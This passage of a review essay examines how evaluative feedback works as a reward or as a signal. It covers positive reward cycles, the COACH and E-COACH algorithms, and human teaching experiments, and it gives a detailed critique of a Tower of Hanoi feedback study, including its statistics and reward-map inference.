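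Ho and colleagues call a loop like this a *positive reward cycle*, which they define as a sequence that returns to where it began, includes at least one wrong move, and earns more than the behaviour the teacher wants. They prove that a learner who maximises reward cannot learn that behaviour from fixed feedback that contains such a cycle. The problem also occurs in practice. In 1998, researchers rewarded a program for progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle, and it learned to ride in circles (Bahrpeyma, 2026, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*). This failure helped motivate the work on potential-based shaping.

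A teacher who comments on each move may not know which kind of learner is listening, so it would help to have a program that copes with several kinds of feedback. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposed E-COACH, a version of COACH for tasks that people or programs attempt repeatedly. Its rule is

$$e \leftarrow e + \frac{\nabla_\theta\, \pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\gamma^t f\, e$$

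The sum e grows throughout an attempt, so each comment also gives credit or blame to all the moves before it. The factor γᵗ gives less weight to later comments. The original COACH has no such factor, so when the feedback consists of task rewards, it plans as if γ were 1 and may choose a large distant reward over a smaller nearby one that is worth more after discounting.

Shah and colleagues compared E-COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on a grid of 100 squares. They gave each program 150 attempts of up to 1,000 moves and repeated the whole run ten times.

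| Feedback on a move | Q-learning | TAMER | E-COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task's immediate reward | did well | did poorly | did well |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | did well | did well | did well |
| Advantage | did well | had difficulty | did well |

TAMER considers only the next move, so immediate rewards lead it to choose badly when the good rewards come later. It probably has difficulty with advantages because they change as the learner improves, though Shah and colleagues mention other experiments in which TAMER handled them well.

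They also prove that E-COACH converges under all three kinds of feedback. For right-or-wrong feedback, however, the proof assumes that a learner who follows the teacher's policy receives the endless sum 1 + γ + γ² + …. If the attempt ends at the goal, the praise ends too, and the learner is in the same position as Fido at the door, where finishing earns 1 and walking back and forth earns 4.74. E-COACH passes later comments back to earlier moves, so it can learn to walk back and forth instead of finishing, whereas the basic rule of COACH applies each comment only to the move just made.

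### How people teach

Ho and colleagues used positive reward cycles, loops of actions that earn a learner net positive reward, to find out how people expect learners to interpret feedback. Teachers should avoid creating these loops if they think of learners as collecting rewards, but they have no reason to avoid them if they use rewards to signal which moves are right.

Participants recruited online trained virtual dogs in a garden of nine tiles. The dog started at the bottom left and had to go up two tiles and right two tiles to the house, keeping out of the four flowerbed tiles at the bottom right. After each step, the participant chose feedback between −1 (a mild shock) and +1 (treats), with scolding at −0.5 and praise at +0.5. The researchers focused particularly on a six-step loop that goes up two tiles, right one, down two through the flowerbeds and left one to the start.

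| Experiment | Participants | Learner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 39 | 24 dogs, one step each | 36 people created a positive cycle; the six-step loop earned +1.20 on average |
| 1b | 80 | the same, with only physical or only verbal feedback | 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 created a positive cycle |
| 2a | 37 | one dog, faultless on days 6 and 7 | the loop earned +0.67 on day 8 |
| 2b | 41 | one dog, faultless on days 5 to 11 | the loop earned +0.19 on day 12, not clearly different from 0 |
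| 3a, 3b, 3c | 180 each | six programs that learned from the feedback | people taught the whole task far more successfully to programs that read feedback as labels |

The participants in Experiment 1a created these loops even though most of them thought a dog would find them attractive. Of the 39, 35 said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing at all. Their feedback mostly followed one of two patterns. Fifteen people rewarded right steps and punished wrong ones. Another sixteen rewarded any step onto the path, even one away from the house, which makes it still easier to earn treats by walking back and forth. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier report on the same data by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one participant whose feedback resembled that of a teacher training a reward-maximising dog.

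In Experiment 2 the dogs followed a script, so they improved regardless of what the participant did. Participants gave smaller rewards for right steps as the dog improved, which the advantage reading predicts, but the rewards did not disappear and still averaged roughly +0.4 after seven faultless days. On the last day of Experiment 2a, 24 of the 37 participants still gave the loop a positive total.

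The third set of experiments is the most informative about whether teachers adapt, because the learners could now exploit the teachers' feedback. Four of the six programs maximised reward, two using Q-learning and two planning ahead with a map of the garden. The other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. The learner was a dog that made a random step 20% of the time in 3a, a dog that never did in 3b, and a four-year-old boy in 3c. Training lasted ten days of at most ten steps each.

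All six programs learned to stay on the path, but the reward-maximising ones often stayed there collecting praise instead of going inside. Their teachers did not respond by cutting the rewards for intermediate steps. In 3a, these rewards differed by less than 0.002 between the two kinds of learner (p = 0.86), and 3b and 3c showed no reduction either. The programs that planned ahead exploited praise best, but in 3a they received slightly more of it than the Q-learners. The task itself was not too hard, since all six programs learned it when simulated teachers rewarded only the final step and punished mistakes.

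### The best reply for reinforcement

A defender of the reinforcement account can accept all these results, because only a learner who looks ahead would exploit a positive reward cycle. If γ is 0, Fido on the last tile goes inside, since that earns him a biscuit and stepping back earns nothing. Feedback that works poorly as an incentive for a far-sighted learner can work well for a short-sighted one, and people may have short-sighted learners in mind.

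Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found evidence for this in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*. They recruited 791 people, and kept 749 after exclusions, to teach dogs to walk to a door from any of four tiles in a row. The dog started next to the door, so the teacher first had to lure it away. An ideal teacher would need 11 steps on average, and participants were allowed 40. The ranges in the table cover both participants who could preview the effect of a comment and those who could not.

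| Learner | Dogs trained successfully |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, γ = 0 | 47–51% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.1 | about 47% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.45 | 35–37% |
| Q-learning, γ = 0.9 | 22–25% |
| Label reader that adds up its feedback | 30–33% |
| Label reader that averages its feedback | 26–27% |

People were thus most successful with a reward learner that ignored the future, and did worse with the label readers. They also adapted their feedback as they taught. When Chuang and colleagues shuffled the order of each participant's comments on the same move, no simulated learner reached the target policy. This is consistent with the finding that teachers failed to cut rewards that learners were exploiting, because people could hardly teach this task without changing their feedback along the way.

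The comparison with the label readers supports reinforcement less strongly than it appears to. Chuang and colleagues show that the averaging label reader is itself a Q-learner with γ = 0. It differs from the most successful learner only in its learning rate, which shrinks with every comment on a move, whereas the most successful learner's rate stays at 0.9. The gap of more than 20 percentage points therefore reflects how quickly old comments lose influence. That speed matters a great deal in a task where the teacher must first praise walking away from the door and later punish it.

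With γ = 0, a learner that collects immediate rewards behaves the same way as one that follows labels, so neither set of experiments can separate the two. The experiments do make it unlikely that people teach as if learners add up praise over the long run. Ho and colleagues also concede that the two accounts overlap, since praise would hardly work as a signal for "right" if it were not pleasant. Their learners had no negative rewards of their own, such as a dislike of walking. The six-step loop earned 1.20 in Experiment 1a, so a dog for which each step was worse than −0.20 would have had no reason to go round it.

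The experiments concern teachers, but the participants in a puzzle study are learners. Research that Ho and colleagues cite suggests that learners also look for the meaning behind a comment. People took praise as a good sign when they thought the teacher did not know their ability, but as a bad sign when they thought the teacher knew it. A simple reward would have the same effect in both cases. A solver who hears "good move" from a computer probably takes it mainly as information, but the evidence for this is indirect.

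### Scores of +2 and −2

Suppose a feedback program for the Tower of Hanoi, similar to that of Gupta and colleagues, gives +2 for a move that brings the solver nearer the target and −2 for one that leads away from it. Every move in the puzzle is reversible, so no move can change the distance d to the target by more than 1. If moves that leave the distance unchanged score 0, the score is always

$$f = 2\,\big[d(s) - d(s')\big]$$

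When we add up the scores along a trajectory, the distances of the intermediate states cancel, leaving twice the distance at the start minus twice the distance at the end. A loop starts and ends in the same state, so its total is zero and Fido's trick no longer works. Walking back and forth, for example, earns +2 and −2 in turn.

The formula is potential-based shaping with a potential of −2d and γ = 1, so adding it to a solver's existing reward leaves the best policy unchanged. It is less suitable as the *only* reward. The target 1112 is eight moves from the start, so every route that reaches it earns 16 points, whatever its length. A solver who cared only about points and did not discount them would have no reason to hurry. With γ below 1, the shortest route earns the most. A step forward and back then gains a little (2 − 1.8 = 0.2 if γ is 0.9), but the solver loses more than that by arriving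 later.

Moves that leave the distance unchanged are common. Each state belongs to a triangle of three states that differ only in the position of the smallest disk. Three moves around the triangle lead back to the starting state, so the changes in distance must add up to zero. Three changes of +1 or −1 cannot add up to zero, so at least one side of the triangle must leave the distance unchanged. The puzzle has 27 such triangles, which means at least 27 of its 120 connections are of this kind. For example, moving from 0000 to 2000 leaves the distance unchanged when the target is 1112.

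If the program marks these sideways moves as *good*, a solver can shift the smallest disk back and forth between pegs 0 and 2 and earn 2 points each time. With Gupta and colleagues' limit of 12 moves for this target, the efficient solution earns 16 points, but a solver can earn 24 by making four sideways moves before solving the puzzle, or by making only sideways moves. Both legal moves at 0000 are also now "good", so a solver who reads the comments as labels can no longer tell from them which move leads to the target.

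If the program marks sideways moves as *bad*, no loop can produce a net gain in points, but the smaller mistake loses more points. A sideways move wastes one move and permanently loses 2 points. A step away from the target and back wastes two moves, but the return earns back the 2 points lost. A solver who wanted points would therefore rather step away from the target than move sideways.

Saying nothing about sideways moves would come closest to a score of 0, but silence can also have a meaning. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which teachers used silence differently depending on whether they had been told the program would treat it as approval or disapproval. In a puzzle experiment that leaves some moves without comment, researchers should tell participants what silence means.

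### Why such scores resemble advantages

A score based on the difference between two values is similar to an advantage. If the long-run value of a state is −2 times the number of moves remaining, the advantage of a move is its score minus the solver's average score in that state. For a beginner who moves nearer the target half the time and away from it half the time, the average is 0, so the scores of +2 and −2 equal the advantages. For a solver who moves nearer nine times in ten, the average is 1.6, and the advantages are +0.4 and −3.6. The program still gives this solver +2 for moving nearer, although that move is now only slightly better than the solver's average.

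A COACH learner would hardly be affected. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that subtracting the same amount from every comment in a state does not change the average update, so the scores push the learner in the same direction as the true advantages would. The subtraction can greatly affect a Q-learner. Adding 1 to every score would give every loop a positive total, because a step forward would score +3 and the step back −1.

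Recent research on programs has also moved from fixed potentials to ones derived from values. Bahrpeyma's review describes methods that use the learner's current value estimates as the potential and revise them during training. If the potential equals the value V of the learner's own policy, the task reward and the shaping term add up to

$$r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This is the temporal-difference error, the amount by which a step turned out better than expected. Its average for a given move is the advantage. A shaped reward of this kind already accounts for what the learner can expect from the next state, so it measures how good the choice was rather than how pleasant the state is.

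Bahrpeyma also separates signals that add to the task reward from signals that replace it, because the classical guarantee applies only to added signals. In a puzzle experiment with feedback, participants know the target and also hear comments. If they want to reach the target and also enjoy collecting points, scores of +2, 0 and −2 should leave their eventual soft-optimal behaviour unchanged, provided that γ is close to 1 and attempts end at the target. A lasting difference from a group without feedback would then have to come from something else, such as better planning. But if the program praises sideways moves, a liking for points could produce a difference by itself. Solvers who collect points would put off the last move until they had almost reached the limit, while those who treat the comments as information would have no reason to wait.

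## What feedback does to performance and transfer

Feedback may help people solve one puzzle without making them better at the next, because a solver who sees "bad move" on the screen can try something else without learning anything from the comment. To study both performance and transfer, Gupta and colleagues gave some people comments on four-disk puzzles, then gave everyone five-disk puzzles without comments.

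### Five ways to practise

Gupta and colleagues recruited 238 people in one week of July 2023 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Participants earned $6 plus a performance bonus of up to $4. The researchers excluded 78 people who reported earlier experience with the puzzle, which left 160. The performance comparison uses 100 of them, 20 in each of five conditions. The other 60 took part in additional sessions for the reward analysis.

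Each participant attempted ten four-disk puzzles (training) and then five five-disk puzzles (transfer). Both phases used the same starting position and limited participants to one and a half times the minimum number of moves, rounded up. The four-disk targets were 8 to 15 moves away, so the limits were 12 to 23 moves. The five-disk targets were 16 to 31 moves away, with limits of 24 to 47.

The conditions differed only during training:

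| Condition | What participants received | Points for an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | nothing beyond the target and their score | 10 × (moves allowed − moves used + 1), or 0 if unsolved |
| Numeric feedback | "good move +2" or "bad move −2" after every move | the same, plus 2 × (good moves − bad moves) |
| Optional feedback | the same comment on their last move, if they pressed a button | the same as without feedback, minus 1 per request |
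| Sub-goal | the gateway on the efficient route (1110 or 2220), to reach first | the same as without feedback, plus 5 for reaching it |
| Sub-goal with numeric feedback | both | the same as without feedback, plus both extras |

Without feedback, for example, a participant who reached 1112 in the minimum of eight moves earned 50 points, and one who needed all 12 moves earned 10.

Because the points differed between conditions, Gupta and colleagues compared participants on a common percentage score. The score is 100 for the shortest solution, falls with every extra move and is 0 for an unsolved puzzle. Median scores for solved attempts were close in all conditions, so most of the difference in scores between conditions came from the share of attempts solved.

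The common score does not remove the difference in incentives. A comment of +2 gives a participant both information and points, and this design cannot separate their effects. The points were at least too few to make extra moves worthwhile. Each one lost 10 points and could earn at most 2, so a participant who wanted points had good reason to finish early, even if the program gave positive comments on moves that made no progress.

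A more basic uncertainty is whether the groups differed in ways unrelated to feedback. Gupta and colleagues describe five separate experiments and write that they recruited participants for each one randomly, which is not quite the same as randomly assigning one pool of people to five conditions.

### Success rates

| Condition | Training: solved, of 200 attempts | Transfer: solved, of 100 attempts |
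|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 58% | 28% |
| Numeric feedback | 91.5% | 41% |
| Optional feedback | 62% | 35% |
| Sub-goal | 52.5% | 22% |
| Sub-goal with numeric feedback | 94% | 54% |

Gupta and colleagues used t-tests to compare each of the two groups that regularly received comments with the group that had no feedback. The p-values for numeric feedback were 1.59 × 10⁻¹² in training and 0.039 in transfer. For sub-goals with numeric feedback, they were 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁷ in training and 7.17 × 10⁻⁴ in transfer. Scores rose from trial to trial in the groups with comments but did not improve consistently in the group without feedback.

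Sub-goals alone did not help. Gupta and colleagues suspect that participants found it confusing to keep two targets in mind. The combination of sub-goals and comments had the best results, but it is not clear that the sub-goals added anything. The difference in transfer between 41% and 54% has a p-value of about 0.07, even on the generous assumption that all attempts are independent.

Participants in the optional-feedback condition seldom asked for feedback, so they practised under almost the same conditions as the group without any. Yet they solved 35% of the transfer puzzles, seven percentage points more than the group without feedback and only six fewer than the group with numeric feedback. Two groups of 20 people can evidently differ by several points even when their training is nearly identical.

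### Solving the puzzle without learning it

The 91.5% success rate in training looks like strong evidence of learning, but a solver could do even better without learning any route.

An efficient route alternates between the smallest disk and a larger one, because moving the smallest disk twice in a row wastes a move and moving a larger disk twice in a row puts it back. A solver who follows this rule has a choice only when moving the smallest disk, which can go to either of two pegs. Choosing the wrong peg adds one move, because the disk can go straight from there to the right one. A route of n moves from the start contains n/2 such choices, rounded up, and the limit allows exactly that many extra moves.

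So a solver could toss a coin at every choice, correct each mistake as soon as the comment appears, and solve every training puzzle within the move limit. For the target 1112, the worst case is four wrong guesses on top of an eight-move route, for a total of 12 moves, which is exactly the limit.

Each wrong guess is a sideways move, and Gupta and colleagues do not say what comment the program displayed after those moves. The strategy works if the program displayed "bad move" or nothing. If it displayed "good move", the comments would have been useless for these choices, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate above 90%.

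The rising scores suggest that participants with comments learned something, though part of it may have been how to use the comments. The same problem affects any scheme that pays people according to the change in long-run value. Under such a scheme, the best move immediately pays the most, so someone who considers only the next payment can play well, but only while the payments continue.

Transfer is better evidence because nobody received comments there. It is also a demanding test, since a memorised opening would mislead the solver. If the target has the largest disk on peg 2, the efficient route with four disks starts by moving the smallest disk to peg 1. With five disks, four rather than three must gather on peg 1, so the smallest disk has to go to peg 2 first. If participants who had practised with comments really did better in transfer, they probably learned something more general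 than a sequence of moves, such as the need to clear the largest disk first.

People given feedback may have learned from seeing more complete solutions rather than from the content of the comments. The group with numeric feedback solved 183 training puzzles, while the group without feedback solved 116. An experimenter could check this by giving people without feedback enough extra moves to finish as many puzzles. The five-disk test mixes two questions: whether people kept what they had learned, and whether they could extend it to a harder puzzle. It would therefore also help to test everyone on four-disk puzzles once the comments had stopped.

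### Five attempts are not five people

A t-test assumes independent observations, but attempts by the same person are not independent, because someone who solves one five-disk puzzle is more likely to solve the next. Gupta and colleagues do not state whether they compared single attempts or each person's average.

The tests on the training results probably compared single attempts rather than each person's average. With 20 averages in each group, a p-value of 1.59 × 10⁻¹² requires group means about 3.3 standard deviations apart, and 1.71 × 10⁻¹⁷ requires about 4.7. But an average of only ten solved-or-unsolved attempts varies a lot by chance, so at the observed success rates the expected gaps would be only about 2.6 and 2.9 standard deviations, even if everyone within a group were equally skilled. Treating the 200 attempts in each group as if they came from 200 different people easily produces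 p-values this small.

In training the effect is so large that the mistake would hardly matter. In transfer it does. If ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person, five attempts each inflate the variance of a group's mean by a factor of 1 + 4ρ. The t-statistic shrinks by the square root of that factor, and the test has 38 degrees of freedom (for 40 people) instead of 198. Assuming that the published values do treat attempts as independent, they change as follows:

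| Correlation between a person's attempts | Numeric feedback against none | Sub-goal with numeric feedback against none |
|---|---|---|
| published p-value | 0.039 | 0.0007 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.006 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.055 |

If the correlation between a person's attempts is little more than 0.01, the p-value of 0.039 rises above the usual threshold of 0.05. The true correlation is unknown, but people differ a good deal in how well they solve puzzles, so 0.3 would not be surprising. The whole advantage of numeric feedback in transfer is 13 solved puzzles, and three people who solve all five of theirs contribute 15. Even the simplest test of 41 successes against 28, which treats all attempts as independent, gives a p-value of 0.053.

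The evidence for some benefit is stronger when the groups are combined. The two groups that regularly received comments solved 47.5% of the transfer puzzles, while the two groups with few or no comments and no sub-goal solved 31.5%. At a correlation of 0.3, the p-value for this difference is about 0.03, but the comparison was made after the fact, so it is only suggestive. Comments probably helped people with the harder puzzle, but the result for numeric feedback alone is too weak to establish a benefit.

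### Feedback on moves and feedback on planning

In another series of experiments, feedback on moves did not help once it had stopped. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, had people guide a spider through a web in three steps. Every location held a gain or a loss, and participants could pay $1 of play money to reveal it beforehand by clicking on the location. The gains and losses were at most 4 at the first step and 48 at the last. The best strategy was therefore to check the possible end points first and stop after finding a gain of 48.

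The clicks make planning visible, so the program could evaluate it by computing the long-run value of each possible click, as one would for a move. After a poor click, it highlighted the locations worth inspecting and made the participant wait. The more value the click had lost, the longer the wait. A second group received feedback on their first move instead. The delay again depended on the value lost, and a message named the right direction. A third group practised without feedback. After ten rounds of practice, everyone solved new problems without feedback.

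The scores below run from 0 for choosing a path at random to 100 for an optimal or nearly optimal strategy. The effect size d is the difference, in standard deviations, between feedback on planning and no feedback.

| Test after training | People recruited | No feedback | Feedback on moves | Feedback on planning | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same task | 151 | 77.0 | 73.5 | 94.4 | 0.59 |
| A five-step flight-planning task | 297 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 74.6 | 0.44 |
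| The flight-planning task, 24 hours later | 297 | 57.6 | 49.0 | 81.2 | 0.69 |
| A task with equally large rewards at every step, used for both training and test | 179 | 59.0 | 63.0 | 77.2 | 0.61 |
| Planning a cheap road trip | 1,380 | 43.9 | 48.8 | 52.2 | 0.18 |

Callaway and colleagues used participants rather than single attempts as the unit in all their analyses, which makes these results firmer than those from the Tower of Hanoi. The 24-hour delay is a proper test of retention. About 84% of participants returned after it, at similar rates in all three groups. On the road trip, the benefit was small, and feedback on planning was not clearly better than feedback on moves (d = 0.08, p = 0.20).

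In the first experiment, people trained with feedback on planning began by inspecting an end point in 97.7% of the test rounds, compared with 66.1% for people trained without feedback and 64.5% for those trained with feedback on moves. This difference statistically accounted for the whole gain in score, so the training seems to have taught one specific habit. A follow-up experiment supports this interpretation: people kept using the strategy in an environment where it was not especially effective.

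Another experiment tested the parts of the feedback separately. People who only had to wait after a poor click scored 77.7, and people who were only shown what they should have done scored 71.8. Neither group differed clearly from people without feedback, who scored 75.8. People who got both parts scored 87.5 (d = 0.32). Callaway and colleagues consider the delay especially critical, but these scores mainly suggest that people need both the delay as a penalty and an explanation. The Tower of Hanoi comments had only a small penalty and no explanation.

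Feedback on moves apparently helped with the Tower of Hanoi but not with the spider task, and a likely reason is that the spider's web held new rewards in every round. "You should have moved left" applied only to the round just played, whereas advice about where to look stayed valid. In the Tower of Hanoi, the rules and the connections between states never change, so feedback on a move is also informative about later puzzles. Both results fit the idea that people retain what they learn from feedback when the evaluated choice comes up again.

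Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, also used long-run value to decide what to tell people, but gave instructions instead of judgements. Their participants managed a virtual kitchen, assigning parts of each order to workers with different abilities. It was sometimes better to leave a worker idle until a more suitable job came up. An algorithm searched through simple if-then rules for the one that would raise the total result most if people followed it. That rule may not address the most frequent mistake, since a frequent mistake may have little effect on the total.

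In randomised experiments, participants who saw the chosen rule did better than those who saw no rule or one selected by a simpler method. In the harder version, the chef left after two of the six rounds, so participants had to unlearn what had worked before. With experience, participants also improved in ways the rule did not mention. Bastani and colleagues take this as a sign that participants understood the reason for the rule and were not just obeying it.

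### Help on request

In the optional condition of the Tower of Hanoi study, participants lost one point for each request for feedback and ten for each wasted move. Checking a doubtful move was therefore worthwhile, but participants mostly chose not to.

People can also make the opposite mistake when help is free and more powerful. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani reported an example in 2025, from a 12-week experiment with 216 chess-club members (number from Glessmer, 2026, *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*). All of them played training games against a program that alerted them to critical positions without giving away the solution (*AI-Enabled Chess Training*, a description of the platform). After the player moved, the program confirmed that the move was the best one or revealed and explained the one they had missed. A randomly chosen half of the players also had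 a button that revealed the best move before they chose.

Players with a button for on-demand AI help improved by 30%, while those without it improved by 64%, one of the researchers reports in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. The button raised performance in the training games but lowered it in tests without help. Players pressed it about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last. They also completed 24% fewer training games than players without the button, so some of the loss may come from less practice. The harm was concentrated in positions that were difficult but within the player's reach. The gap remained in tests weeks after the training ended, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

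This is the best evidence here on what remains after assistance stops, but it concerns only the button. Both groups received the alerts and the comments after each move, so the experiment does not measure the effect of either. Glessmer notes that both groups improved more than club members without access to the platform. However, those members were not a randomised control group, and players who sign up for 12 weeks of training may be keener than those who don't.

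In *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, Riedl and Bogert followed 52,000 players on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to request computer analysis after a success than after a failure. Yet feedback on failures was associated with better later performance, and feedback on successes with worse. Because players chose when to ask, part of this pattern may reflect who asks and when, rather than learning. If it does reflect learning, a program that comments on every move has an advantage over one that waits for requests, because it also covers the mistakes people would rather not look at.

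According to the *guidance hypothesis* from research on movement, people who receive constant feedback come to rely on it and do worse when it stops, which would be a reason to give feedback less often. The evidence is divided. *Effect of Reduced Feedback Frequencies on Motor Learning in a Postural Control Task* compared four groups who practised a balance task with feedback on 0%, 33%, 67% or 100% of trials. Only the 67% group had improved in a later test without feedback, and no group did better on a related balance task. In *More Feedback Is Better than Less*, people learned a new arm movement with sound as feedback, and those who heard it all the time retained the movement better than those who heard it half the time.

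It is unclear how much of this applies to a puzzle, because a solver can think about a comment before making the next move. Gupta and colleagues commented either on every move or, in practice, on very few, so their data cannot show whether commenting on an intermediate share of moves would have prepared people better for the five-disk puzzle.

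## Reward maps with and without feedback

Success rates measure how well people did with and without evaluative feedback on their moves, but not what they were aiming for along the way. Gupta and colleagues therefore estimated how much each group acted as if it valued each state. They conclude that people who receive feedback have a "more structured and organized implicit reward pattern". The resulting reward maps differ between the groups, but two groups with the same goal and different skill would produce similar differences.

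### From moves to maps

Gupta and colleagues compared three conditions: no feedback, numeric feedback, and a sub-goal with numeric feedback. For this analysis they recruited 20 more people per condition, bringing each to 40. They used only training trials 6 to 10, because people might still be learning in the earlier ones, and assumed that rewards stayed roughly constant from then on. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier methods for inferring rewards from imperfect people also assume a fixed policy. Within each condition, Gupta and colleagues fitted one map to the attempts with a target in T2 and another to those with a target in T3. The 40 people in each condition made five attempts each, so each map is based on about 100 attempts.

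Gupta and colleagues made two versions of each map. In one, all 81 states can have a reward. In the other, only eight can: 2200, 1100, 1110, 2220, 0012, 2212, 1121 and 0021. They chose these because they are corners of the smaller triangles in the graph. These are also the states in which an efficient solver is about to move one of the two larger disks. An efficient route into T2 passes through 2200 and 1110, and then through 0012 or 2212 if the second-largest disk has to move again. The other four states play the same role for T3. The eight-state version therefore builds in the assumption that any reward is on these intermediate states of efficient solutions. It also leaves out 25 of the 27 possible targets in each triangle, so it usually can't represent someone who only wants to reach the target.

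The maps are coloured drawings of the state graph, with red for rewards near 1 and dark blue for rewards near 0. Gupta and colleagues describe them as follows, where the "wrong" triangle is whichever of T2 and T3 does not contain the target:

| Maps | All trajectories | Successful trajectories only |
|---|---|---|
| Training, 81 states | Without feedback, reward spreads over both T2 and T3. With comments, and even more with sub-goals as well, it rises in the target triangle and at its corners and falls in the wrong one. | The target triangle and critical states have high rewards in all three conditions. Without sub-goals, some reward remains along one edge of the wrong triangle. |
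| Training, 8 states | Reward in the wrong triangle shrinks from condition to condition and is zero with sub-goals and comments. | The differences are smaller. |
| Transfer, all states | The group trained with sub-goals and comments has more reward in the target triangle and less in the wrong one than the other two groups. | The differences are smaller. |
| Transfer, 8 states | Groups trained with feedback have less reward in the wrong triangle, but the contrast is weaker than in training. | Most of the reward in the wrong triangle disappears. |

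"Structured" seems to mean that reward is concentrated in the target triangle and at the critical states, though the study gives no numerical definition.

### Failures and successes

The algorithm raises the reward of a state when people visit it more often than the algorithm predicts. If someone with a target in T2 gets lost in T3, the algorithm treats the visits to T3 as evidence that the person values being there. Gupta and colleagues attribute the reward in the wrong triangle mainly to failed attempts. People without feedback failed far more often during training, so their maps would contain more of this reward even if everyone had wanted the same thing. The maps of all trajectories therefore largely reflect the success rates.

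Leaving out the failures creates the opposite problem, because the move limit makes it hard to visit the wrong triangle and still succeed. Suppose again that the target is in T2. A solver who enters T3 and turns back through T1 always runs out of moves. A solver who goes on through T3 reaches T2 on move 16 at the earliest, which leaves enough moves for only 13 of the 27 targets. For the other 14, every attempt that enters the wrong triangle fails, so discarding failures removes those visits from all groups.

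Keeping only successful attempts also changes who is being compared. Nearly everyone's attempts remain in the group that received feedback, while those remaining in the group without it come disproportionately from people who worked out the puzzle themselves. The maps of successes therefore represent almost all of one group but the better solvers of the other, so their similarity is little evidence about the effect of feedback.

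Even among successful solvers, the reward maps still differ in one way between conditions. Without sub-goals, the maps show some reward along the edge of the wrong triangle that faces the target triangle. This edge lies on the detour from one triangle to the other, and Gupta and colleagues conclude that these solvers occasionally took that detour. Participants with sub-goals rarely did, but the program had shown them the right gateway and given them five points for reaching it. Because the experiment's design put a reward at the gateway in that condition, finding one there is mildly reassuring about the method but adds nothing to what we know about the participants.

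### One map for 27 targets

Each map combines attempts at up to 27 different targets, with about four attempts per target. Combining attempts at different targets can shift the inferred reward from the targets to the gateway.

Suppose people at a fork can go to a dead end or to a gateway, and from the gateway to A or B. Half have A as their target and half have B. Each person values their own target at 3 and everything else at 0, and chooses soft-optimally with γ = 1. About 95% go to the gateway, and 95% of those go on to their own target. An analyst who pools the attempts sees 95% of people go to the gateway and then split evenly between A and B.

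With the dead end fixed at 0, a reward of 2.36 at each of A and B reproduces these shares, and so does a reward of 2.36 at the gateway alone. The rewards total 4.71 in the first case and 2.36 in the second, so a program with an L1 penalty puts all the reward on the gateway, which nobody in the example values. The puzzle has more connections than this fork, and unlimited data would show which map fits best, but four attempts per target may be too few.

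Pooling can also explain why reward is spread across the target triangle, since the targets are spread across it. A better analysis, which the existing data would allow, would give one shared weight to "the target of this attempt" and separate weights to the other states. If the gateways still had a high reward, the result would be more interesting. It would suggest that people head for the gateway more strongly than a far-sighted solver who wants only the target, perhaps because they cannot plan as far as the target.

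### Same goal, different skill

Suppose everyone wants to reach a target in T2. Without feedback, 60 of 100 attempts go into T2 and 40 into T3, because many people don't know where to put the smallest disk first. With feedback, 90 go into T2 and 10 into T3. If we treat this as a single choice between the two triangles, the inferred gap in reward between T2 and T3 is ln(60/40) = 0.41 without feedback and ln(90/10) = 2.20 with it. Feedback seems to have made the preference for T2 more than five times as strong, although nobody's goal has changed.

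This explanation is especially plausible for the training maps because the comments were still on the screen. A solver who guesses and takes back every "bad move" will usually end up in the right triangle and produce an orderly map without knowing what a gateway is.

Nobody received comments during transfer, so those maps are better evidence of what people had learned. But Gupta and colleagues report that the groups trained with feedback kept improving over the five transfer attempts. This conflicts with the assumption of constant rewards that led them to drop the first half of training. They also interpret the transfer maps as showing faster learning, but a map that combines all five attempts cannot show speed, because a group that started better and never improved could have the same map as one that learned quickly.

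The reward maps are sound as summaries of behaviour, which Rawat and Rust distinguish from inferred preferences. They show that the groups moved through the puzzle differently, and they assign reward to gateways in successful attempts with or without feedback. However, failed attempts, pooled targets or differences in skill could still explain the contrast between the groups.

A stricter test of the same data would assume that everyone wants only the target, and fit one number per group for how consistently its members choose. If this model predicted held-out attempts as well as the reward maps do, there would be no reason to think that feedback had changed anyone's rewards. If the maps predicted better, the groups might differ in their rewards, but they might also differ in how far ahead they plan.

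*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) replaces a formula for people's mistakes with an upper limit on how far each person's behaviour falls short of the best possible. For each person, the method finds all the rewards under which the shortfall stays within that limit, and then keeps the rewards that meet this condition for everyone. In the puzzle, a reward of 1 at the target meets it for all three groups if the analyst allows the group without feedback a large enough shortfall. To reject this common reward, the analyst would need to know from another source that the group was more skilled than its results suggest.

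### What error bars would add

Gupta and colleagues give no margin of error for any map. One way to estimate it is to draw 40 people at random from a group, allowing repeats, and refit the map to all their attempts. Repeating this a thousand times, choosing the penalty again each time, gives a range for each state's estimated reward.

The contrast between whole triangles is probably not due to chance. In the example above, the two gaps differ by 1.79, with a standard error of about 0.39 if attempts are independent. Differences at individual states are less certain. If four people in one group visit a state and one in the other does, the logarithm of the ratio is 1.39 with a standard error of 1.12, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Much of the fine detail in the maps may be equally uncertain.

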